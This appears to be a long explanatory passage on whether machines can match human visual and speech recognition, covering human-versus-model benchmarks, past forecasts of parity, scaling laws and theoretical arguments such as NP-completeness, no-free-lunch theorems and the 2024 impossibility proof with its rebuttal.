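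The best model recognizes materials about as accurately as people overall, but its errors differ from theirs. For *APPCON-BENCH*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and 12 models a computer-generated object and asked which of two others was made of the same material. People were right 80.2% of the time and the best model, Qwen 3.8, 77.0%. The model did slightly better than people when the lighting changed between the pictures (79.9% to 77.3%), but much worse when the shape changed (74.1% to 83.1%). When asked whether two pictures showed the same material, people were right 63.3% of the time, and several models did better.

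Another way to compare machines with people is to ask whether anyone can tell their answers apart. Mengmi Zhang, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues ran more than 25,000 such trials, first reported in 2022. The tasks included listing the objects in a picture, naming its main colour and predicting where a viewer would look. The 1,126 human judges often mistook a machine's answers for a person's. Simple classifiers told the two apart better than the judges did, so there were still differences that people missed. A system's score on standard benchmarks had little to do with how well it passed for human.

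### Sixty-one hours of a child's life

People learn to recognize objects accurately from much less visual experience than machines need. Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues showed preschool children pictures of objects that were incomplete or disrupted, some for only a tenth of a second. Children as young as three could name the objects, and did much better than the AI models in the study, according to Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025). The only models that did as well as the children had trained on more pictures of objects than a child could have seen.

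A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has spent roughly 63 million seconds seeing. OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million images, more than six for each of those seconds. The child has also spent many of those seconds looking at the same few rooms.

Several groups have tried to train networks on what a child sees. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a camera on the head of a child between six months and two years old, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. Their network learned, much as CLIP does, to match the camera's images with what adults were saying at the time. When tested on words such as "ball", it picked the right picture out of four 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP got 67% on the same test. The pictures in this test came from the same child's video. With clean photographs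 of other objects, the network's accuracy fell to about 35%.

Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without any words. Across a range of tasks, their best networks reached an average of 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. That is a lot to learn from so little video, but the networks in both experiments fall far short of what a child can do. The 2023 extrapolation mentioned earlier put human-level accuracy on ImageNet at 20,000 hours of video, or about four and a half years of waking life. Nobody has yet tested this by training a network on that much video from a child's point of view.

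The kind of experience may matter as much as the amount. A child walks around a chair and sees it from all sides, while a network trained on internet photographs may get a million different chairs but only one view of each. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks that had learned from sequences of views and information about how the camera moved. After decades of attempts with other methods, these networks were the first to match human accuracy in experiments on perceiving three-dimensional shape.

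Learning something new from a single example is a separate skill. People who cannot recognise a badly degraded picture usually can once they have seen the clear version, and they can still do so later. In February 2026, NYU Langone described a network that stores what it has learned from earlier images in one module and uses it to interpret new ones in another. It matched people at this kind of one-shot learning, while other leading models without such a module did not. However, it did not acquire this ability quickly, because it first had to train on enough images.

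## Why was the date so hard to predict?

Forecasters could measure how fast error rates were falling, how fast computers were getting cheaper and how much a recogniser improved with more training speech. Extending any of these trends gives a date or a quantity, but small choices, such as which years to measure or what kind of curve to draw, can change the date by decades or the quantity a thousandfold. None of the trends showed when researchers would switch to deep neural networks.

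### Extending the error curve

The simplest method is to assume that the error rate will keep falling at its recent pace. In the mid-1990s Victor Zue, Ron Cole and Wayne Ward wrote in *HLT Survey*, a review of speech and language technology, that word error rates were halving every two years. On Lippmann's 1997 figures for Switchboard, machines got 43% of the words wrong and people got 4%. Closing that gap takes

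log₂(43 / 4) ≈ 3.4 halvings

or just under seven years, so machines should have matched people in about 2004. In fact, the best systems still got about 15% of the words wrong that year.

Zue, Cole and Ward thought machines were still a long way from recognising conversation, and did not make this forecast themselves. Their halving rule fits easier material better. For example, Lippmann reports that error rates on queries to a naval database fell from roughly 20% to 3.6% in about four years, halving every 19 months. Researchers then moved on to harder recordings, where error rates were high again and new gains were easy to make.

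Others measured slower progress. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, another review from the 1990s, reported a more than fivefold improvement over the previous decade. By the early 2000s, a popular estimate was 10% fewer errors each year. Progress was slowest between the two Cambridge recognisers of 1998 and 2000, whose error rates on the same calls were 39.5% and 35.0%, a fall of about 6% a year.

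The table applies each pace to the 1997 error rate of 43%. The last column uses the 5.9% human error rate that Microsoft measured in 2016, instead of Lippmann's 4%.

| Assumed pace | Years to halve errors | Parity at 4% | Parity at 5.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every two years | 2 | 2004 | 2003 |
| Fivefold in ten years | 4.3 | 2012 | 2009 |
| 10% fewer errors a year | 6.6 | 2020 | 2016 |
| Cambridge recognisers, 1998 to 2000 | 11.5 | 2036 | 2030 |

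One of these dates, 2016, is the year Microsoft claimed parity, but a forecaster in 1997 could not have calculated it because nobody had measured the 5.9% yet. The steady 10% a year also averages very different periods. Errors on Switchboard would have taken about 12 years to halve at the pace of 2000 to 2004, but less than four at the pace of 2015 to 2017. The slowest pace in the table gives 2036, close to the median forecast of 2035 that speech researchers made in 2009, after a decade of slow progress.

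In 2005, Moore tried this kind of extrapolation in *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction* and distrusted the results. He had calculated that recognisers would have to make a fifth as many errors to compete with other ways of entering text. If errors fell by 10% a year, recognisers would be good enough for spoken letters by 1995, newspaper text by 2009, conversation by 2012 and strings of digits by 2030.

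The first of these dates had already passed, but recognising spelled-out words was clearly still an unsolved problem, since companies weren't selling products based on it. The last date is just as odd, because recognisers handled digits best. Moore concluded that progress on individual tests gave a misleading impression of steady improvement and the overall trend was much slower.

### From the retina to the brain

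Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on hardware instead. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how powerful a computer would need to be to do everything a brain does, and when such a computer would be cheap.

He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles roughly ten images a second. A vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

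100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because Moravec had no separate measurement of that share.

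The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target. But Moravec thought nobody would spend $20 million on a machine to do what any person can do, so he based his forecast on a $1,000 machine. Computer performance was doubling every year, and at that rate suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

The estimate assumes that all brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. If computing power depends on the number of neurons instead of volume, the brain equals 1,000 retinas, and the total falls from 100 million MIPS to 1 million. This changes the date little, because if computers double in power every year, a hundredfold error in the target moves the date by less than seven years.

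More importantly, Moravec assumed the programs would be ready when the hardware was. He had some evidence that abilities follow computing power. Vision programs could track a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS, and finding solid objects in a cluttered scene seemed to need about 10,000 MIPS. He had no data beyond that.

Price trends could also change suddenly. In 2007, a forecaster wrote that he expected $1,000 machines to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power around 2020. In Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009), he admitted that he had not accounted for graphics processors, which by then did a couple of trillion operations a second for about $500. If one such operation counts as one instruction, 50 of these cards would match Moravec's estimate for $25,000, more than a decade before the 2020s.

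AlexNet, the network that transformed machine vision, needed much less computing power than Moravec thought a brain needed. It trained on two graphics cards in 2012, and if they were about as fast as cards from 2009, they had about 4% of the power in his estimate.

Later networks used far more computing power. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues report in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that a leading ImageNet network of 2019 was trained on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips for six days. Seven Nvidia V100s, a common AI chip at the time, would have matched Moravec's figure. Yet the 2019 network could only sort photographs into categories.

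Moravec did foresee that training a program would take more computing power than running it. He expected factories to train programs on computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of those in the robots, then copy the results into each robot. But he based his date on the cost of running a mind, while the pace of progress in recognition depended largely on how much computing researchers could afford for training.

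### Counting hours of speech

Moore's 2003 estimate gave the amount of training speech a recogniser would need to get close to zero errors, 600,000 to 10 million hours, but no date. Moore reckoned that an 80-year-old has heard about 150,000 hours of speech, so the recogniser would have to listen for between 4 and 70 human lifetimes. His figure for human listening was rough. In a study of 42 American families that he cites, children of professional parents heard about 2,100 words an hour and children in families on welfare about 600.

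For machines, Moore used experiments in which Lori Lamel and colleagues trained a recogniser for news broadcasts on different amounts of speech. In one series, it got 20.7% of the words wrong with 33 hours of speech, 19.1% with 67 hours and 18.0% with 123 hours. The error rate fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the hours doubled. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for hours, this makes a nearly straight line, which Moore extended down to zero errors.

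A straight line can't be right all the way, because it eventually predicts fewer than zero errors. An alternative is a power law, in which each doubling of the hours removes the same *share* of the remaining errors. These two formulas both match the results for 33 and 123 hours:

straight line: error = 18.0 − 4.7 × log₁₀(hours / 123)

power law: error = 18.0 × (hours / 123)^−0.106

For 67 hours, both curves predict an error rate of 19.2%, almost exactly what Lamel's group measured. But the straight line reaches 4% at about 113,000 hours, and the power law at about 170 million, roughly 1,500 times as many. These measurements give no reason to prefer either curve.

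OpenAI later trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and a 2023 version on about 5 million, both within Moore's range. The match is partly a coincidence, because Moore's figures were for recognisers built on Gaussian mixtures and for almost no errors, which Whisper has not achieved. Parakeet, which did better than human listeners in noise, used only about 120,000 hours of transcribed speech, plus recordings without transcripts.

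In 2003, when researchers were asking for collections of 5,000 hours of speech, Moore called the amounts he had calculated "fantastic" and argued that the field therefore needed methods that learn more from the same speech. Researchers did find better methods, but they also obtained the amounts of speech he had calculated.

### What scaling laws predict

In 2017 researchers at Baidu measured learning curves like Lamel's much more thoroughly, using about 50 years' worth of computing time on graphics processors. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained neural networks on larger and larger samples of photographs, speech and text. In every case a power law described the results well:

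error = a × m^−b

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *a* depends on the task and the network, and *b* determines how steeply the error falls as *m* grows. On ImageNet, *b* was 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted. For speech, it was 0.299 when errors were counted in letters rather than words. In both cases, ten times as much data roughly halves the error rate.

Two measurements are enough to fit such a curve. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 29.2% with 120 hours of training speech and 13.8% with 1,200 hours, so ten times as much speech multiplied the error rate by 13.8 / 29.2, or 0.47. If the next tenfold increase had the same effect, the error rate with 12,000 hours would be 6.5%, but it was actually 8.5%.

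Baidu used the same network each time, so it had probably become too small for the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues found that a speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving after about 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million weights after about 860 hours. To stay on the curve, developers have to enlarge the network along with the training set. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) makes a related criticism, that earlier studies showed that power laws exist but could not predict a particular model's error.

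The power law also holds only in the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing. At the other end, Hestness and colleagues expected the error rate to level off above zero, partly because some labels in any large collection are wrong.

Two years later, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used these curves to work out what it would take to beat people. They wanted to reduce the error rate on ImageNet from 19.4% to 5%, again counting only the first guess. By the power law, this takes

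(19.4 / 5)^(1 / 0.309) ≈ 80

times as many photographs, or about 103 million. The network would need about 12 times as many weights. A single chip would take 84 days to go through the photographs once, and about 100 chips could do it in a day. This is a useful budget, but the formula contains no dates. It can't predict when somebody will collect 103 million labelled photographs or decide to pay for the chips.

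The projection also underestimated how many images would be needed. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that Google's ViT-G/14 got 90.45% of ImageNet right, so its error rate was still almost twice the target. The network had trained on a private Google collection, which holds around 3 billion images according to *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023). That is 29 times as many as the projection called for. This is an inexact test of the projection, because the collection uses different categories from ImageNet. Wrong labels in ImageNet explain little of the shortfall, since the network scored only 90.81% on the corrected labels.

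A more likely reason is that the performance curve flattens. *Scaling Vision Transformers* describes its results with a power law that levels off at both ends. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) compares thousands of networks and finds that even perfect accuracy on the original training task might not bring perfect accuracy on a new one.

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much computing power it would take to cut the error rate from 11.5% to the same 5%. They fitted two kinds of curve to past results, and both matched the data about equally well. One curve implied 100,000 times as much computing power, at a cost of about $100 billion. The other implied 10 trillion times as much, at a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. They did not expect anyone to pay either price, and concluded that further progress would need more efficient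 methods.

None of these curves can predict a better method. Hestness and colleagues found that improved network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper, and wrote in 2017 that such advances often depend on "unreliable epiphany". The error curves that Moore extended in 2003 came from Gaussian mixture models, so they could not show how well deep networks would do with the same recordings.

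### An old idea and other people's chips

Early versions of the winning method existed in the 1990s, so a forecaster at the time would not have had to imagine it. *HLT Survey* mentions speech recognisers that combined neural networks with hidden Markov models, and convolutional networks were already reading cheques.

Researchers could not easily tell which existing methods would improve most on bigger computers. Small neural networks had been only about as good as rival methods, and researchers had little chance to try large ones. Thompson and colleagues trace this problem to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described the limits of simple networks but noted that adding layers might overcome them. Researchers largely abandoned the idea because their computers were too slow. Forty years later, deep networks were still too slow for most large tasks.

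Progress depended partly on hardware and data from outside the field. Graphics processors, developed mainly for video games, gave laboratories much more computing power. According to Thompson and colleagues, laboratories then increased the computation used for their largest systems about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, mostly by using more chips for longer. The training data came from photographs, captions and transcribed recordings that people had put on the internet for their own reasons. A forecaster in 1997 trying to predict when speech recognition would reach human level would also have needed to predict the market for computer games and the growth of the web.

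### Rare cases and moving targets

A recogniser learns common things first, which helps explain why the last errors take so long to remove. Suppose half of all pictures show things common enough to learn from 1,000 training photographs. Another quarter show things ten times rarer, which take 10,000 photographs to learn, and the next eighth show things that take 100,000. A recogniser that identifies only what it has learned would have an error rate of 50% after 1,000 photographs, 25% after 10,000 and 12.5% after 100,000.

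Each halving of the error rate takes ten times as much data, as in Baidu's measurements. Going from 50% to 25% takes 9,000 extra photographs, while going from 3.1% to 1.6% takes 90 million. This is only one possible explanation, and Hestness and colleagues found no theory that predicted the steepness of their curves. But it shows how a machine can quickly become good enough to impress people and then take many years to match them.

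The date also depends on the test. ViT-G/14 got 90% of ImageNet right but only 71% of ObjectNet, which has photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. Someone who had forecast "human-level object recognition" for 2021 could call the forecast right or wrong depending on which test they chose.

Changing the human baseline moves the date even if the test stays the same. On calls between friends and family, Microsoft's machine had already matched Microsoft's transcribers, with an error rate of 11.0%. If its errors had fallen by 10% a year, it would not have matched the 6.8% error rate of IBM's best transcriber until about 2021.

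### Did forecasting get easier?

Progress arguably became predictable once researchers understood scaling, and some evidence supports this over short periods. Moore's timeline of the field in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* includes a January 2016 forecast by Xuedong Huang of Microsoft that speech recognition would reach parity with people within three years. Microsoft claimed parity nine months later.

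*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes human-level performance as "far from true" for both object and speech recognition. This was fair at the time, but the first claim of human parity on ImageNet came less than two years later.

Huang had the advantages of a narrow test, an error rate already close to the human one, and his own team working on the problem. His broader forecast was less accurate. In December 2015, according to the same timeline, he said computers were less than five years from understanding people perfectly, but they still could not do so by the end of 2020.

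The 2019 projections by Hestness and colleagues are a better test of scaling laws, and the results are mixed. For images, the projection was too optimistic. For speech, they calculated that reducing the share of wrong letters from 9.5% to 4% would take 33 times as much training data. If they started from the 11,940 hours that Baidu had used in 2017, that is about 390,000 hours. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours in 2022, so the projected amount of data was realistic. It's harder to say whether the projected error rate was right, because OpenAI reported Whisper's results on other tests.

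Current vision-language models pose the same problem. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of what a picture implies but doesn't show, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and people 93.1%. If each new model gains as many percentage points as GPT-6 Astra did, the second one from now will pass the human score. If each instead removes the same share of the remaining errors, about a third, passing it will take five models. The two existing scores fit both patterns equally well, and neither pattern predicts how much time will pass between models.

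## Do mathematics or the theory of computation rule it out?

No known theorem shows that machines cannot recognise images and speech as well as people. Several theorems show that no method can be right about every image, fast on every problem or good at learning everything, but these limits also apply to brains, which can still recognise chairs and voices.

### The argument from existence

The main argument that a machine could match human recognition has three premises: brains recognise patterns, brains are physical, and a machine can do whatever a physical system does.

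Some philosophers dispute what the argument assumes about brains. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that general AI is impossible, accept that brains are physical but dispute the premise about machines. The strongest form of that premise is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer, if necessary a quantum one, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Simulating a brain would also require the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Even then, they add, the simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

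These objections matter less for recognition than for general intelligence. A simulated brain that recognised chairs would be a chair recogniser, whether or not it could predict anything else. A recogniser also doesn't have to simulate a brain, because it only has to give the same answers as one.

The premise about machines isn't even necessary for digital images. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels usually consists of three million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^3,000,000 such photographs, a finite number with about 7.2 million digits. In principle, a table could list the name that a given person would most often give to each photograph, and a program could look it up. Naming photographs of a fixed size therefore can't be one of the uncomputable problems, which no program can solve. The same is true of recordings of limited length.

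Such a table would not fit in the universe, so the open question is whether a program of practical size could do the job and whether anybody could find it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted arguments against language models by the kind of limit claimed. A surprising number depended on whether a machine could learn the task from a feasible amount of data.

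The argument from existence also tests any supposed proof that machines can't reach human level. If the same proof would show that brains can't reach it, the proof either contains a mistake or concerns a harder task than the one brains perform.

### One image, many scenes

A photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine the scene. A grey pixel may show white paint in shadow or dark paint in bright light, and a small chair nearby can produce the same outline as a large one further away. The vision scientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that a visual system has to add assumptions about the physical world, for example that surfaces are mostly smooth.

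Mathematicians call a problem well-posed, following Jacques Hadamard, if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data changes it only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is ill-posed. *Ill-posed problems and regularization analysis in early vision* shows that most problems in early vision, such as working out depth or motion, are ill-posed. Poggio, Torre and Koch (1985), in *Computational vision and regularization theory*, describe a general remedy called regularisation. The program looks for the scene with the lowest value of

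mismatch with the image + λ × roughness

where λ sets how strongly the program prefers smooth surfaces.

Suppose a program has measured a distance of 2 metres at one point and 4 metres at another, but has no measurement for the point halfway between them. Any distance there would fit the data. If roughness is the sum of the squared differences in distance between neighbouring points, 3 metres gives a roughness of 1² + 1² = 2, while 7 metres gives 5² + 3² = 34. The program chooses 3 metres because it gives the lowest roughness. This is sensible if all three points lie on one sloping wall, but wrong if the nearest point is on a chair and the other two are on the wall behind it.

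Marroquin, Mitter and Poggio (1987), in *Probabilistic Solution of Ill-Posed Problems in Computational Vision*, discuss the limits of the standard method and propose using probabilities instead. The program looks for the scene with the highest value of

p(image | scene) × p(scene)

This has the same form as the rule that speech recognisers used around 2000, with scenes instead of words. The second factor can allow for jumps in depth at the edges of objects. A neural network trained on photographs learns such assumptions without anyone writing them down.

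People also depend on such assumptions. Most people who look into the hollow back of a mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them, because almost every face they have seen bulges outwards. Ill-posedness explains why any visual system sometimes makes mistakes, but it doesn't give brains an advantage over machines.

### Problems that take too long

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call the class of such problems P. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where checking a finished grid is quick but solving the puzzle seems to require trying many possibilities.

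A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved this.

One NP-complete problem in vision is deciding whether a drawing made of straight lines could show a set of solid, flat-faced objects. It comes from the blocks world, which vision researchers studied for much of the 1960s and 1970s. Kirousis and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes* that the problem is NP-complete even if exactly three faces meet at every corner. One approach is to label each line as an edge that sticks out, an edge that points inwards, or the outline of an object on one side or the other. With four possible labels per line, a drawing with 20 lines has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible labellings.

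NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no program can solve every such drawing quickly, but it may still solve nearly all the drawings anyone cares about. In the 1970s David Waltz wrote a program that crossed out labels that clashed at a shared corner. It usually ran fast, because each label it removed ruled out others. *A Linear Complexity Procedure for Labelling Line Drawings of Polyhedral Scenes* (Parodi and Torre, 1993) used vanishing points, where parallel edges seem to meet in a perspective drawing, to label drawings in time proportional to their size. People don't solve the worst cases either. Many look at a drawing of an impossible staircase for some time before they notice anything wrong.

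Searching a picture is a similar case. Suppose a program has to find an object in an image of 10 by 10 pixels without knowing anything about which pixels belong together. Any of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) subsets of pixels might be the object. *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (Tsotsos, 1989) proved that this "bottom-up" search is NP-complete in the size of the image, and *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (Rensink, 1989) gave a simpler proof. But if the program can use knowledge of the target, the search time grows only in proportion to the number of items on display.

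Tsotsos (1990), in *Analyzing vision at the complexity level*, noted that living things search remarkably well and concluded that they must be solving an easier problem. One way to make the problem easier is to assume that an object fills a compact patch. If the program tries patches of ten sizes at each of the 100 positions, it has to check only 1,000 patches. Viola and Jones's 2001 face detector used this shortcut by checking only square windows. Kube (1991), in *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, objected that the hard version was never a realistic description of what brains do. Either way, the proof is an argument against only one design for a visual system, so it doesn't rule out machine vision.

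### A network that exists and a network that someone can find

Defenders of neural networks have a theorem of their own. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single middle layer can approximate any continuous function. More exactly, take any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then there is a network *g* with

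|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε for every input *x* in the region

as long as it has enough units. The function inside the units can be almost any continuous function except a polynomial.

If a recogniser's scores for "chair" and "table" vary continuously with the pixel values, some network can therefore reproduce them as closely as anyone likes, but the theorem sets no limit on the size of that network. One crude method gives each small region of the input space its own group of units, which together produce the right score there. Dividing each pixel's brightness into ten ranges would then require 10⁷⁸⁴ groups for a 784-pixel picture of a digit.

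Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks can represent enough, but say the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite set of examples will find the right weights. They also object that it covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas the world is open and keeps changing. Training is a more serious difficulty than the bounds, which are not a problem for photographs because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white.

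*Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a network of three units, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. It shows that deciding whether any weights would make the network get every example in a training set right is NP-complete. *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) extends the result to a network whose units respond gradually, but the problem becomes tractable if the number of inputs stays fixed.

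Blum and Rivest concluded that people looking for a perfect training method could not avoid the difficulty by keeping the network simple. Making the network more complex can help. They described one that is hard to train but becomes easier with a more powerful representation, as Das (2026) notes in the abstract of a talk on the paper. Modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce every label. So finding weights that fit is easy in practice for large networks, and the hard part is doing well on new examples.

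### No learner is best at everything

The mathematician David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each dark or bright. Two programs have learned that dark–dark means "night" and bright–bright means "day", and now they have to classify dark–bright and bright–dark. Program A uses only the left pixel, so it answers "night" and then "day". Program B calls any image with a bright pixel "day". The correct labels for the two new images could be any of four combinations, and the table shows how many labels each program gets right in each case.

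| True answers for dark–bright and bright–dark | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Night, night | 1 | 0 |
| Night, day | 2 | 1 |
| Day, night | 0 | 1 |
| Day, day | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other program would also average one out of two, including one that guessed at random. The theorem applies to every learner, so a brain would also do no better than random guessing when averaged over all possible worlds. Brains and machines can learn because the actual world is not a random choice from those worlds. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, and a chair remains a chair when it moves to the left. A learner does better when its built-in assumptions match such facts.

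Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat made a more practical version of this argument in 1992. They divided a learner's average squared error, leaving out noise in the data, into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a learner's average answer over many training sets is from the truth. Variance measures how much its answers change from one training set to another. Suppose an object is 10 metres away. A flexible program, trained on three different sets of examples, estimates 6, 10 and 14 metres. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 10.7. A more rigid program estimates 7, 8 and 9 metres, so it has a bias of −2 metres and a variance of 0.7. Total error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the rigid program does better despite its bias, with a total error of 4.7 compared with 10.7 for the flexible one.

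More training examples reduce the variance of a flexible learner, but Geman and his colleagues thought that difficult problems in machine perception would need far too many examples, and that designers would have to build in the important properties. They concluded that the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for such problems.

Over the following decades, they proved partly right. The shared weights of LeCun's convolutional networks are one such built-in property. But researchers also obtained far more examples than anyone had thought feasible in 1992. In 2020 a Google team tested a vision transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million photographs and slightly better after training on about 300 million.

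The trade-off is also less strict than it had seemed. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error on new examples often rises as a network gets large enough to fit its training set exactly, then falls again as the network grows further. In any case, the 1992 argument was about learning from a blank slate. Because of evolution, brains don't start from one, and machines don't have to either.

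### The 2024 proof

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went further and published a proof that no feasible method can produce human-like AI by learning from data. They apply it to general intelligence and to its main parts, including perception, so if they are right, it also covers human-level vision and hearing.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, such as a digital image, and each behaviour is another string, such as a name for the image. The engineer has to find a program, no larger than some fixed size, that gives a response a person might give, slightly more often than chance would. "Slightly" means by at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.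 With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, an advantage of one in 10,000 would be enough. The method may fail to find such a program most of the time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given example strings, each labeled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

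Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, as if they were situations and human responses.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

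Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the weak point in the opening step. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its labels like a secret code. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People shown a photograph of a chair nearly always call it a chair, and photographs follow regular patterns. A method that learns from such data might fail completely on scrambled strings, and so be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance.

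If the proof worked, it would also rule out learning much simpler tasks. Every step stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of ImageNet", yet AlexNet learned those labels well in 2012. Guerzhoy's simplest example is learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the midpoint, which is obviously possible. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no method can learn *every* pattern that a small program could produce, which computer scientists already knew.

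This is again the difference between a worst case and a particular case. Guerzhoy compares it to an NP-complete problem that asks whether a list of either-or conditions can all be true at once. The problem is easy if no condition has more than two alternatives. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim that training could never bring AI to human-level cognition, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

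Brains are also a problem for their proof. Children learn from other people what counts as a chair, and evolution somehow produced brains that can do this. Guerzhoy argues similarly in the 2026 paper that if producing organisms that can speak is an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution had billions of years and did not learn from samples of human behaviour. But children have only a few years, and the simplest explanation for their success is that the patterns are learnable with the right built-in assumptions.

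### When the world changes

Landgrebe and Smith offer a different argument, based on systems in which the past is a poor guide to the future. They illustrate it with a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of these is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has one win for each loss, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who each started with a dollar have $131 on average, but the typical player has half a cent. Mathematicians call such a process non-ergodic because the average over many players differs from what one player experiences over time.

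Training a recogniser minimises its average error on past examples. That error is a reliable guide to its error on future examples only if they come from the same source in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so this condition never holds and a good test score does not guarantee good performance on future examples.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, as the networks' lower scores on Shankar and colleagues' new photographs show, but that doesn't make success impossible. People also learned to see from past examples, in the same changing world. Somebody from 1990 might not recognise a smartphone as a telephone, but would soon learn, and developers can retrain a network. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that partial models of human abilities can work, and they give mostly correct syntax as an example.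 Naming the objects in a photograph may well be another.

### Errors that nobody can avoid

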